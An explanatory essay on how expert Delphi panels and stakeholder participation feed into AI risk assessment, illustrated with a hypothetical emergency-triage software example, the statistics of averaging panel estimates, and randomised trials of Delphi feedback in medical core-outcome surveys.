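# Expert Delphi panels and stakeholder participation in AI risk analysis

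## What a risk assessment asks of people, and the two ways of asking

AI risk assessment means identifying what harm an AI system could do, judging how likely and serious that harm is, and deciding whether to accept it. Engineers who assess a pump or an aircraft wing can draw on decades of failure records, but assessors of AI systems often have few or none. Their estimates and rankings of the risks therefore depend heavily on people's judgement.

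Two kinds of method collect that judgement. In expert elicitation, researchers gather specialists' views by a fixed procedure, often as probabilities. The best-known form is the Delphi study, in which panellists answer anonymously in two or more rounds. Between rounds they see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Participatory methods let stakeholders who are not specialists help find, rank or judge risks. A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses or regulates an AI system or is affected by it. These methods range from a public consultation, such as one held by OpenAI, to an afternoon workshop with a dozen patients.

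### Identification, estimation and evaluation

Suppose a hospital buys software for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency when they arrive at the emergency department. A nurse enters the patient's complaint, age and vital signs, and the software returns an urgency level. Annex III of the EU's AI Act, printed in *AI Act Documents*, lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, so this software would warrant a serious risk assessment.

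*Risk management* (2019), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), divides risk assessment into three steps: identifying, analysing and evaluating risk. The analysis step is largely the same as what Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call risk estimation in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*.

Risk identification produces a list of what could go wrong. The software might underrate a heart attack in a woman whose symptoms do not match the textbook. It might misread a complaint that came through an interpreter, or go offline on a Saturday night. A developer, a triage nurse and a patient would each write a different list, and a hazard that nobody lists will not be estimated later, however good the estimators are.

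Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to each item. In triage, undertriage means giving a sick patient too low an urgency level, and overtriage means giving a patient too high a one. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) modelled both in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. They projected that AI-assisted triage could miss 12 to 38 fewer critical cases per 10,000 emergency visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These figures are based on an assumed prevalence and alarm threshold, not counts of actual patients.

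Risk evaluation means deciding whether that is tolerable. If the low ends of the two ranges go together, and the high ends do too, the hospital accepts between three and four extra false alarms for each critical case it catches. Ashour and El-Banna point out that such overtriage can worsen crowding and so harm other patients. A larger study would narrow the ranges, but it could not settle how many hours of other people's waiting one early diagnosis is worth. Touzet and colleagues leave the tolerable level of risk to policymakers for this reason, and describe the underlying questions as matters for democratic deliberation.

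### Where the records run out

Nuclear engineers reduced the role of opinion in risk estimates by breaking catastrophic failures down into smaller events. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, gave each event a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole failure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) explains why this technique transfers badly to AI. It works when engineers can specify in advance how a system can fail. A language model in an open-ended setting can produce errors that look like correct output, and its developers cannot find the causes by inspecting its internals.

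Jackson and colleagues sort the available evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgement. Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, indicate whether a capability exists but are of little use for estimating how often someone will use it to do harm. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records seldom let assessors separate the AI's contribution from the human's. Assessors therefore rely on experts to estimate what they need to know but cannot measure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, uses expert estimates in its cyber-risk models to link an AI model's benchmark score to the extra success an attacker would gain from using it, because no verifiable data connect the two.

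Risk assessment requires judgement even where counts exist, because someone has to decide what to count. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The low figure may reflect a stricter definition of undertriage that counts only cases involving harm.

Expert judgement does not replace data. Jackson and colleagues regard the growing reliance on elicitation as partly a stopgap for evaluations that fail to capture real-world risk. They add that experts struggle to give informed answers without prior data to calibrate on.

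### A Delphi study, step by step

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, ran the first Delphi experiment in the early 1950s to estimate how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American industry. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, and their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. They filled in five questionnaires, roughly one a week. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) reports that by the last questionnaire the largest answer was only about three times the smallest. The results were not openly published for about ten years. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) then gave the aim as "the most reliable opinion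 consensus of a group of experts".

RAND wanted an alternative to committees. In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) cites studies in which the member who talked most swayed the group's opinion, but influence over the group did not correlate significantly with competence. He lists three remedies that define the Delphi method: anonymity, controlled feedback, and a statistical summary in place of a negotiated group opinion.

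A study begins by recruiting experts. Brown mentions several marks of an expert, including standing with peers, years of experience, access to relevant information and self-rated competence. None of these reliably identifies an expert. Dalkey found no significant correlation between individuals' self-ratings and their accuracy, although subgroups of more confident panelists were slightly but consistently more accurate than the whole panel. The pool of experts is also small for AI. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful estimates need people who know both the domain and AI, and that such people are rare.

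The organisers then ask a specific, answerable question. For the triage software, they might ask, "What is the probability that, within twelve months, the software gives a low urgency level to at least one patient who then dies or suffers lasting injury because of the delay?" Each panellist answers alone. The organisers send back the median (the middle answer) and the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the answers). *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a procedure in which the organisers invite panellists outside that range to defend their answer or reconsider it. The organisers circulate the reasons without names, and everyone may revise their answer. Brown's full version has four questionnaires, including one for criticism of the reasons given so far.

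An invented panel of five, with two rounds, shows what happens to the numbers.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency physician | 2% | 4% |
| Software engineer | 5% | 8% |
| Triage nurse | 10% | 12% |
| Patient-safety researcher | 20% | 15% |
| Statistician | 60% | 40% |
| **Mean** | 19.4% | 15.8% |
| **Median** | 10% | 12% |
| **Full range** | 58 points | 36 points |
| **Interquartile range** | 15 points (5% to 20%) | 7 points (8% to 15%) |

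After the first round, the physician and the statistician lie outside the interquartile range, and both explain their estimates. The statistician writes that the hospital sees 80,000 visits a year, so even one such error per 100,000 visits would mean a chance of about 55%. The physician writes that a nurse checks every level and can override it. Three panellists had not considered the number of visits and raise their estimates. The other two had underestimated the effect of the nurse's check and lower theirs. The spread shrinks on both measures. The mean falls because the statistician's estimate drops sharply, while the median rises because it depends only on the middle estimate.

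Whether the panel has agreed depends on the consensus threshold, the share of answers that must fall close together before a study reports agreement. In the second round three of the five answers, or 60%, lie within five points of the median, up from two in the first. That counts as consensus under a 60% threshold but not under an 80% one. Organisers should fix the threshold before they see any answers, since they could otherwise choose one to suit the answers. Dalkey's version had no threshold. He made no particular attempt at unanimity and regarded a spread of opinion in the final round as normal. Some disagreement is still worth removing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who polled 272 experts in three rounds, value revision partly because it clears up differences that rest only on misunderstood definitions or thin reasoning.

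The last step, aggregation, turns the final answers into one figure. RAND preferred the median, and Dalkey gives a modest guarantee that it is at least as close to the truth as the answers of half the panel. If the true probability is above the median of 12%, everybody who answered less than 12% is further off than the median, and likewise for answers above 12% if the true probability is below it. The median can still be badly wrong. It also doesn't reflect how far the statistician's 40% is from the other answers, since it would still be 12% if the statistician had answered 90%. Where a rare disaster matters more than the typical case, a reader needs the spread and the dissenter's reasons as well as the median.

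*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in most cases opinion converges markedly from round to round. It is less clear how much of this convergence comes from the feedback. In a RAND experiment that Dalkey describes, 23 people answered twenty factual questions and revised their answers after feedback, while 11 others reconsidered theirs without it. On all but two questions, the second group converged about as much as the first, and its answers were as accurate. However, the second-round interquartile range lay inside the first-round range on all twenty questions with feedback, compared with thirteen without it. Dalkey took these results to mean that rethinking was a major factor in the convergence, and that social pressure or shared information also contributed.

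Convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, and early tests of accuracy gave mixed results. Brown reports a trial in which student groups forecast sixteen economic series, and the Delphi groups beat those that used conventional methods. But in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaire techniques.

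Later users have altered the procedure. In a modified Delphi, panellists start from a list the organisers have drawn up, usually from the literature or interviews, and sometimes meet between rounds. A policy Delphi sets out the opposing positions on a decision and the arguments for each, without trying to reach agreement. A real-time Delphi has no rounds. Panellists log in when they like, see the current distribution of answers and change their own as often as they wish.

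### Participatory forms

Participatory methods have no standard procedure as well known as Delphi. Five forms recur, and they differ in what the organisers provide and what they receive.

In a wiki survey, participants see two statements at a time and choose the one that matters more to them. For the triage software, the pair might be "it does not understand my accent" and "no human looks at me for an hour". Participants can also add their own statements for later participants to vote on. The organisers supply a short starting list and receive a longer one, ranked by how often each statement wins. Because the ranking covers only importance, a statement at the top may describe something that almost never happens.

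Scenario writing asks participants for a short story about the system in use, months or years from now. IEC's *Risk assessment standards* describes the wider family of scenario analysis as defining a plausible scenario and working through what might happen under various developments. A carer might write about a father who learns which words get him seen sooner and tells his neighbours. The organisers provide a prompt and some background on the technology, then read the stories and sort them into types of harm, so the organisers rather than the participants judge how to classify the harms.

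A workshop brings people together in a room or on a call with a facilitator. One method, which IEC calls the structured what-if technique, combines guidewords such as "timing" or "amount" with prompts that begin "what if?" or "how could?". Participants might ask what happens if the software is slow on the night of a major accident, or if a patient arrives unconscious and without a name. The workshop requires a description of the system and a few hours of the participants' time, and it usually produces a list of hazards with causes and possible safeguards. Participants can build on each other's ideas immediately, which is difficult with a questionnaire, but the most talkative person has an advantage, as in a committee.

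In a participatory audit, users or affected people examine the system itself. For example, patients who speak little English could describe the same chest pain in their own words and compare the urgency levels the system assigns. The organisers must provide access to the software, or at least to its outputs, and they receive documented failures that an engineer can reproduce. Such an audit can show that a failure exists but not how often it occurs, because the participants looked for failures and did not sample ordinary visits.

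A citizens' assembly is the slowest and most expensive of the five. Organisers choose several dozen people or more by lottery, adjusted so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear and question specialists and advocates, deliberate in small groups over several days, and vote on recommendations. This format therefore suits evaluation far better than estimation. An assembly on triage software, for example, could use the estimates of missed cases and false alarms to recommend a limit on each, with reasons.

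### Who is asked, and how

Organisers of a risk assessment choose whom to ask, specialists or affected people, and how to ask them, whether in anonymous rounds, in open discussion or in a single survey. Either group can be asked in any of these ways, as the triage software shows. People often combine the two choices by contrasting "expert Delphi studies" with "stakeholder workshops" as if these were two ends of one scale.

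| | Specialists | Affected people |
|---|---|---|
| **Anonymous rounds** | Physicians and engineers estimate the chance of a fatal delay and revise | Former patients rate which errors they could least accept and revise |
| **Open discussion** | Clinicians and developers work through "what if" prompts | Patients and carers debate how many false alarms one caught case is worth |
| **Single survey** | Triage nurses report how often they override the software | People in the waiting room report whether they understood the questions |

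The IEC standard lists the Delphi technique, together with brainstorming, interviews and surveys, among "techniques for eliciting views from stakeholders and experts". Participants don't need formal expertise to answer Delphi's anonymous questionnaires and respond to feedback, and a patient who defers to consultants in a meeting may gain more from anonymity than the consultants do. Workshops can also consist of experts. The one behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues had 22, from fields such as AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. The nominal group technique combines private answers with group discussion. As IEC describes it, members first give their views individually, then discuss them, and then vote in private.

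The distinction matters when results differ. Suppose a Delphi panel of physicians rates the triage software as low risk, but a workshop of patients comes away alarmed. The patients may know something the physicians do not. Or one frightening story told early in the workshop may have influenced the rest of the discussion, as it could have among physicians too. Often the two groups also have different tasks, with the physicians estimating a probability and the patients saying what risk they could accept. When the participants, the format and the task all differ, an assessor cannot tell which difference produced the gap.

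To separate the causes, a study has to hold one choice fixed and vary the other. In 1967, Dalkey varied the manner of asking, using ten graduate students in two groups of five. Each group answered ten factual questions by anonymous questionnaire and ten in a structured discussion with a randomly chosen leader. He had expected the discussions to do better, because people can pass on more information face to face. The questionnaire answers were somewhat more accurate, though the difference was significant on only one of his measures. The questionnaire answers from the second round were also more accurate than those from the fourth and final round. Ten students answering almanac questions provide weak evidence for any rule about AI risk, but the same people answered in both formats, so a difference in expertise cannot explain the result.

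## Arguments for relying on experts and for involving those affected

One argument for asking a panel of experts about a risk is that specialists know more about it than other people do. Another is that averaging their answers removes some of their remaining error. The evidence for the first argument is mixed. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe an experiment in which employees of a computing company and naval personnel answered factual questions in separate Delphi panels. Accuracy rose from round to round on questions from a panel's own field and fell on other questions. But Rowe and Wright also cite evidence that expertise is more useful for judging current conditions than for forecasting change, and many questions about AI risk are forecasts.

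### What averaging does to errors

The second claim follows from arithmetic. Suppose four panellists estimate how many critically ill patients per 10,000 visits the hospital's triage software will rate as less urgent than they are, and the hospital later counts 24.

| Panellist | Estimate | Squared error (distance from 24) | Squared distance from the panel's average (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 196 | 400 |
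| B | 20 | 16 | 100 |
| C | 30 | 36 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 1,296 | 900 |
| **Average** | 30 | 386 | 350 |

The last column measures the spread of the answers. For any set of estimates and any true value,

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread.

Here 386 − 350 = 36, which is the square of 6, and the panel's average of 30 is 6 cases too high. The identity holds because each panellist's error is the panellist's difference from the average plus the average's difference from the truth. Squaring that sum gives the two squares plus a cross term. The cross terms cancel over the whole panel because the differences from the average add up to zero.

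The spread is never negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the panellists. It can still be larger than the squared error of the best panellist. B was only 4 cases off, so a hospital that knew this in advance would do better to ask B alone. The identity applies only to the mean, so the median, which RAND preferred, has no such guarantee.

Disagreement does not by itself make a panel more accurate. If a fifth panellist guessed 200, the panel's average would rise to 64, and the average squared error would grow by more than the spread.

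Agreement does not necessarily improve the panel's average either. Suppose that after seeing the others' answers, each panellist moves halfway towards the average, so that the estimates become 20, 25, 30 and 45. Three of the four are now closer to the truth, and the average squared error falls from 386 to 123.5. But the spread falls by the same amount, from 350 to 87.5, and the panel's average is still 30. A Delphi round improves the average only if it moves the answers as a group towards the truth, for instance because the panellists learn something new from one member's reasons.

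### Panellists who make the same mistakes

How much a larger panel helps depends on whether its members tend to err together. Let σ² be the variance of each panellist's error, a measure of how widely it scatters, and let ρ be the correlation between any two panellists' errors. A ρ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they rise and fall in lockstep. The variance of the average of n judgements is then

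σ²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

In the sum of the n judgements, the individual errors contribute nσ² to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of panellists contributes ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the formula. As the panel grows, 1/n approaches zero and the variance approaches ρσ², which adding panellists cannot remove. The table shows the share of a single panellist's variance that remains.

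| Panellists | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| 20 | 5% | 24% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 20.8% | 50.5% |

If panellists' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from one panellist to five removes 40% of the variance in their average estimate, and adding another 95 removes less than a further 10% of the original variance. Even an infinitely large panel would be only as precise as two people with unrelated errors. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) state generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

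Errors become correlated when people learn from the same sources. Ten emergency physicians who trained on the same guidelines and read the same trials may all overlook the same thing. If their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging their estimates leaves 55% of the error variance of a single estimate. Replacing five of them with equally accurate triage nurses, whose errors correlate at 0.5 with each other but only at 0.1 with the physicians', lowers that to 35%. Recruiting another ninety physicians instead would lower it only to 50.5%. The correlations are invented, but the example shows why Rowe and Wright recommend panels of five to twenty people from different specialities. They also cite two experiments with panels of between three and eleven members, neither of which found a clear difference in accuracy between the sizes.

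A new panelist can improve the panel's average estimate even if they are less accurate than the existing members. If two people's errors are unrelated and neither person consistently estimates too high or too low, the average of their estimates has a smaller variance than the more accurate person's estimate, as long as the other person's variance is less than three times as large. A patient who knows far less about triage than a physician might still be accurate enough to improve the average.

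Averaging the panel's estimates does not remove a bias that every member shares. Suppose the whole panel assumes that nurses will catch half of the software's errors, when nurses actually catch a quarter. Every estimate of the errors nurses miss is then a third too low, and so is the average, regardless of the panel's size.

*Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, describes a mistake of this kind that British scientists made after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. They assumed that soil would quickly immobilise the radioactive caesium that had fallen on sheep pastures. This was true of the clay soils of southern England, but in the acidic, organic soils of Cumbria, in the north-west, the grass kept absorbing the caesium and the sheep ate the grass. Officials had assured farmers that the problem would last a few weeks, but it lasted much longer.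 Consulting more scientists who made the same assumption would only have made the wrong answer seem more certain.

### Fiorino's three reasons for participation

The officials also told the Cumbrian farmers to keep their lambs out of the valleys, although the fields had no fences and the farmers could not control where the flocks went. They required five days' notice before a sale, but farmers decide when to sell as the market and the lambs' condition change. Any sheep farmer could have pointed out both problems, though it is less clear that a farmer would have corrected the error about soil chemistry.

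Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gave three arguments in 1990 against leaving risk decisions to officials and experts. *Democracy And The Precautionary Principle* (Tickner and Ketelsen, 2001) quotes all three.

The substantive argument is that lay people's judgements about risk are at least as sound as experts'. Sackman, the RAND critic of Delphi, also saw considerable evidence that the opinions of laymen and experts are often indistinguishable. The argument is too strong as a general rule, since the farmers knew more than the scientists about sheep but not about caesium. A narrower version is easier to defend. Affected people know how a technology works in daily use, and their errors have different causes from specialists' errors, so they can supply missing facts and expose assumptions that a whole panel shares.

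The normative argument is that people in a democracy should have a say in decisions that put them at risk, even if they do not make the estimates more accurate. Fiorino (1989) gives the example of people who worry more about a hazardous waste site in their neighbourhood than about radon, a radioactive gas, in their homes. Radon is the greater risk, both to each person and in total. Fiorino does not consider these people irrational, because they are judging by other criteria, such as whether the site would disrupt their community. Better statistics on radon would not show those criteria to be mistaken.

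Defenders of expert decision-making reply that elected representatives already give the public a say, and that officials who follow those representatives' instructions and consult scientists will decide more rationally than the public would. This argument has some force for a government agency but less for a company that assesses its own AI system, because nobody elected the company.

The instrumental argument is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. A series of test burns at a hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, was meant to reduce uncertainty about the risk, but according to the National Academies, it only increased the controversy. Measuring emissions could not address two of the opponents' concerns. Some feared that an incinerator would encourage industry to produce more waste, and others suspected that by the time the results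 arrived, too much money would have been spent on the plant for the government to refuse it.

The instrumental argument is the easiest of the three to abuse. Organisers who want only acceptance can stop listening once the protests stop, whether or not the decision has improved.

### Joining analysis with deliberation

*Understanding Risk* turns these reasons into a way of organising an assessment. The committee defined analysis as the use of rigorous, replicable methods to answer factual questions, and deliberation as any process in which people raise issues and consider them together. The 1996 committee rejected the view, taken in an influential 1983 National Research Council report, that describing a risk for decision-makers is the last step, a summary of finished science that requires little further judgement. An assessment has to be scientifically sound, but it also needs "the right science",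 because a careful summary is of no use if the scientists have studied the wrong question.

EPA's reassessment of dioxin, a group of toxic chemicals, illustrates the difference. The agency spent $6 million synthesizing an estimated $1 billion worth of research, largely to settle how strongly dioxin causes cancer, but the science remained in dispute. Even a firm answer would have been only part of what most decisions required. For example, a town deciding whether to accept a waste incinerator also has to consider many other chemicals, illnesses other than cancer, and existing pollution.

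In Chester, Pennsylvania, a poor and largely African American city, deliberation changed the analysis. Chester already had two oil refineries, a trash incinerator and several other hazardous sites when a company proposed a plant for decontaminating soil. The state planned to estimate the additional health risk from that one plant. Community representatives objected that the city already bore more than its share, and EPA's regional office agreed to assess the combined pollution from all sources. The residents changed the question that scientists had to answer, without disputing the state's methods or supplying better figures.

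The committee summed up the relationship as "deliberation frames analysis, analysis informs deliberation". It wanted the two to alternate throughout an assessment, starting with the definition of the problem, and it held that anyone who wants to restrict participation should have to justify doing so. Ortwin Renn's three-step procedure, which divides the work among interest groups, experts and randomly chosen citizens, is one way to do this.

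The National Academies committee acknowledged that little was known systematically about which forms of participation work, so its advice rested mainly on case studies and the members' experience. Broad deliberation takes time and costs money, and people who profit from delay can demand more deliberation. The committee thought a simple standard procedure was enough for many routine decisions. Its recommendation to alternate is well reasoned and supported by good examples, but the examples do not show how often the approach succeeds.

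### Who decides what counts as severe

A simpler arrangement would have experts supply the facts and the public supply the values. Some scientists have asked for a strict separation of the two. Shrader-Frechette reports in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts* that in 1994 a review committee criticised recent risk studies by the National Academy of Sciences for blurring the line between assessing risks and managing them. The committee wanted every assessment to distinguish conclusions based on facts from other judgements. This separation would protect the estimates from political pressure and keep specialists from presenting their preferences as findings.

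To test the arrangement, suppose a hospital must choose between two versions of its triage software and asks experts which one causes fewer severe harms. Per million visits, the versions have these (invented) results:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from delay | 6 | 9 |
| Lasting injuries from delay | 50 | 20 |
| **Severe harms, if only death is severe** | 6 | 9 |
| **Severe harms, if lasting injury is also severe** | 56 | 29 |

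Version A is safer if "severe" means death, but version B is safer if it includes lasting injury, with about half as many severe harms. The experts cannot say which version to buy, even though they know every number in the table. They need a definition of "severe" before they can start counting, so the hospital cannot collect the facts first and consult the public afterwards.

Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in US coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per employee. *Understanding Risk* uses these figures to argue that the choice of a measure is "value laden". Deaths per ton is a more useful measure for a government that needs a certain amount of coal, and deaths per employee is more useful for a union leader. Counting lost years of life gives more weight to the death of a young person than to that of an old one. Counting every death equally is also a choice, because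 it treats a motorcyclist who accepted the risk the same as the pedestrian the motorcycle hit.

So the simple arrangement fails both as a sequence of steps and as a division between two groups of people. The distinction still partly holds, because once the hospital has defined "severe", the number of severe harms under version A is a matter of fact that patients cannot change by voting. Facts also matter for the definition, since a physician can tell patients how often a delayed stroke diagnosis leaves someone unable to speak, and people who have lived with that condition can say how bad it is. Fiorino's *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* describes a similar conclusion by the policy scholar Harvey Brooks, who thought that society could resolve technical disputes only by making experts and generalists talk to each other continually.

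If a Delphi panel leaves "severe" undefined, one panellist may estimate deaths while another estimates deaths and injuries, so the spread of their answers combines a disagreement about facts with a disagreement about values. Averaging reduces error only when the quantity being estimated has a true value. If seven people think a lasting injury is severe and three do not, nobody can find out who was right by counting harms later. An average of their views is a compromise that needs some other justification, such as a fair vote.

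### Whether a Delphi panel agrees or conforms

Sackman's most serious criticism of Delphi was that it produces agreement by suggestion. Panellists know that the organisers will publish the median as the best estimate, so showing it to them between rounds, he argued, in effect gives them the "correct" answer. Those who disagree also know that holding out may mean another tedious questionnaire for everyone.

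He compared this with an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. Sherif asked people how far it moved. Their answers differed when they were alone, but in groups of two or three they soon settled on a common figure, although the light had never moved. Delphi panels also typically converge within three or four rounds.

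Sackman doubted that Delphi panellists had thought hard enough to have views worth defending. He timed himself answering a Delphi questionnaire of 207 questions, and it took him 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds a question.

Comparisons of accuracy are the best reply to the objection that feedback only makes people conform. If that were all it did, a Delphi panel should have no consistent advantage over an average of people who never saw each other's answers. Rowe and Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than such an average in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary group meetings, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in one.

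These counts weaken Sackman's charge but don't refute it. Many of the studies used students and simplified versions of the method. Conformity could also improve an average by luck, for example by pulling one absurdly high answer closer to the rest. Rowe and Wright concede that feedback consisting only of averages may encourage the group pressure that Delphi was designed to prevent, and trials that vary the feedback suggest that reasons are more useful. Sackman's objection therefore applies most strongly to studies that give participants only numbers as feedback.

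Organisers can let readers judge how much of a panel's agreement came from the procedure by publishing the first-round answers, the only ones that panellists give independently. Sackman complained that most investigators did not report how widely these answers varied. In one study he cites, the first estimates of the value of an average electronic transaction ranged from one cent to $100. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to add rounds in the hope of forcing a consensus when panellists have firm grounds for different forecasts.

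### Token participation

Critics of participatory methods say that the participants have no influence. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, a US policy analyst, arranged forms of citizen participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed informing and consulting people in the middle, among the rungs she called tokenism, because officials can listen and then do what they had already planned. Tickner and Ketelsen quote her distinction between an "empty ritual of participation" and real power to affect the outcome. Most forms of participation used in risk assessment rank low on the ladder, since the organisers usually decide what to do with the results.

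Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, brought the charge against AI developers and warned of "participation-washing". They point out that billions of web users already help build AI systems, for example when their clicks are recorded or when they solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Much of this work happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay. Consultations tend to be short, and workshops can become a performance when a city requires them for a permit.

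Their deeper objection concerns scale. A company may consult people in one place while it develops a product, but its profits depend on selling the product elsewhere at little extra cost. Patients in one city might help shape the triage software, and hospitals in fifty other cities would then use it on patients nobody had consulted.

Some evidence supports the charge. Large US corporations adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), this improved the products but was very unlikely to empower the participants. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, conclude from earlier research that most participatory AI projects end up "performative". Stakeholders largely comment on separate details of how a system is implemented, while others make the main design decisions.

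Defenders can reply that this is an argument for better participation. Sloane and colleagues themselves propose asking for consent, paying people for their work, designing each consultation for its setting, and building long-term partnerships in which developers share what they know. *Understanding Risk* adds that organisers should involve people before drafting a proposal, and should cover travel and technical advice for those who cannot afford them.

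How much harm tokenism does also depends on the purpose of participation. If patients report that the triage software misunderstands their accents and the developer fixes it, the workshop has improved safety even though the patients had no vote. That satisfies the substantive reason for participation, but to satisfy the normative one, the hospital would have to give up some discretion, for instance by promising in advance either to adopt the patients' limit on missed cases or to explain publicly why it did not.

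The remedies do not solve the problem of cost. Sloane and colleagues accept that consultation is often prohibitively expensive, and that partnerships need constant upkeep and do not scale smoothly. They doubt that a company under commercial pressure can practise the most demanding kind of participation.

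## Experiments that change who is on the panel or whose answers it sees

The clearest causal evidence on panel composition comes from medicine, where patients and clinicians rate how important different treatment outcomes are. Doctors can combine the results of different trials only if the trials report the same outcomes, so researchers agree on a minimum list, called a core outcome set. Many use a Delphi survey to choose the outcomes, and some have built randomised trials into those surveys.

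Researchers can randomly assign whose answers each participant sees between rounds, or which panel a volunteer joins. If the resulting groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the feedback or the panel caused the difference. Roles such as patient and surgeon cannot be randomly assigned, so a gap between patients' and surgeons' ratings might come from their ages or incomes as well as their roles.

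### Patients and surgeons who see each other's scores

Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, added an experiment to each of three Delphi surveys. Two were for core outcome sets, one for colorectal cancer surgery and one for breast reconstruction. The third was for a list of what surgeons should tell every patient before oesophageal cancer surgery. Patients and health professionals, mostly surgeons and specialist nurses, rated each item from 1 (not essential) to 9 (absolutely essential).

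In the second round, all participants saw their own earlier scores. A random half also saw how their own group had scored each item (peer-only feedback). The other half saw the patients' and the professionals' scores side by side (multiple-group feedback). The cancer surveys showed average scores, and the breast survey showed the share of people who had scored the item 7 or higher. Between 164 and 259 people answered the second round of each survey. A group retained an item if at least 70% of its members scored it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% scored it 1 to 3.

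The type of feedback had almost no effect on how often participants revised their scores or on the average size of the changes. With either type, participants changed about half of their scores, except for the professionals in the oesophageal survey, who changed more than three quarters. But between 3% and 22% of the items were kept under one type of feedback and not under the other.

Both results can be true because a count of revisions doesn't show their direction. In the first round of the colorectal survey, patients gave "passing blood" an average score of 7, and professionals gave it 5. In the second round, 79% of patients in the trial arm with peer-only feedback (about 33 of 42) scored it 7 or higher, compared with 55% (about 24 of 44) in the arm that had also seen the professionals' score. The threshold for retaining an item was 70%, so only the patients with peer-only feedback retained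 it.

The colorectal patients rated 46 items in the second round. Both arms retained 9 of them and dropped 27. The peer-only arm alone retained another 6, and the multiple-group arm alone retained another 4, so the arms disagreed on 10 of the 46 items, or 22%. Their lists were similar in length, at 15 and 13 items, but more than half of the 19 items retained by either arm were on only one list.

Some of that disagreement was due to chance rather than feedback. If exactly 70% of all such patients consider an item essential, an arm of about forty people is roughly as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, so two arms will disagree about half the time even if they see identical feedback. For about a third of the items on which the arms disagreed, the shares of patients who considered the item essential differed by less than five percentage points.

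A later trial gives an idea of how much two groups can disagree by chance. Chalmers, Coulman and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development*, divided health professionals by odd and even record numbers in a survey about obesity surgery. In the first round, the two groups, of 57 and 66 people, received the same questionnaire and disagreed on 11% of the items. In the second round, one group also saw a list of the five top-rated items in each section. This extra feedback changed little, and the disagreement between the groups fell to 4%.

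Brookes and colleagues also tested whether second-round scores for each item differed between the arms. Across patients and professionals in the three surveys, 21 of 240 tests showed a difference at the 5% level, when about 12 would be expected by chance. Some of the differences are hard to explain. For example, professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did, but patients who saw the professionals' ratings were less likely to call the item essential than patients who did not.

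The evidence that multiple-group feedback brings patients and professionals closer together is stronger. In all three surveys, they agreed on whether to retain an item more often with multiple-group feedback than with peer-only feedback: 74% versus 65% of the time for colorectal surgery, 94% versus 82% for breast reconstruction, and 78% versus 65% for oesophageal surgery. The oesophageal percentages cover different sets of items because patients and professionals with peer-only feedback received different questionnaires. But on the 29 items everyone rated, the average gap between patients and professionals was 0.23 points with multiple-group feedback and 0.40 without it.

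The colorectal survey shows what this agreement consisted of.

| Items in the second round | Peer-only feedback | Multiple-group feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Retained by patients and professionals | 10 | 10 |
| Retained by patients only | 5 | 3 |
| Retained by professionals only | 11 | 9 |
| Dropped by both | 20 | 24 |
| **Agreement** | 65% | 74% |

The two arms had the same number of items that both groups wanted, so all of the extra agreement came from items that both groups dropped. In the breast survey, jointly retained items rose by one and jointly dropped items by three. A panel of patients and engineers assessing triage software could reach agreement in the same way, with patients dropping a hazard that worried only them. To detect this, readers would need each group's first-round ratings as well as the percentage of agreement.

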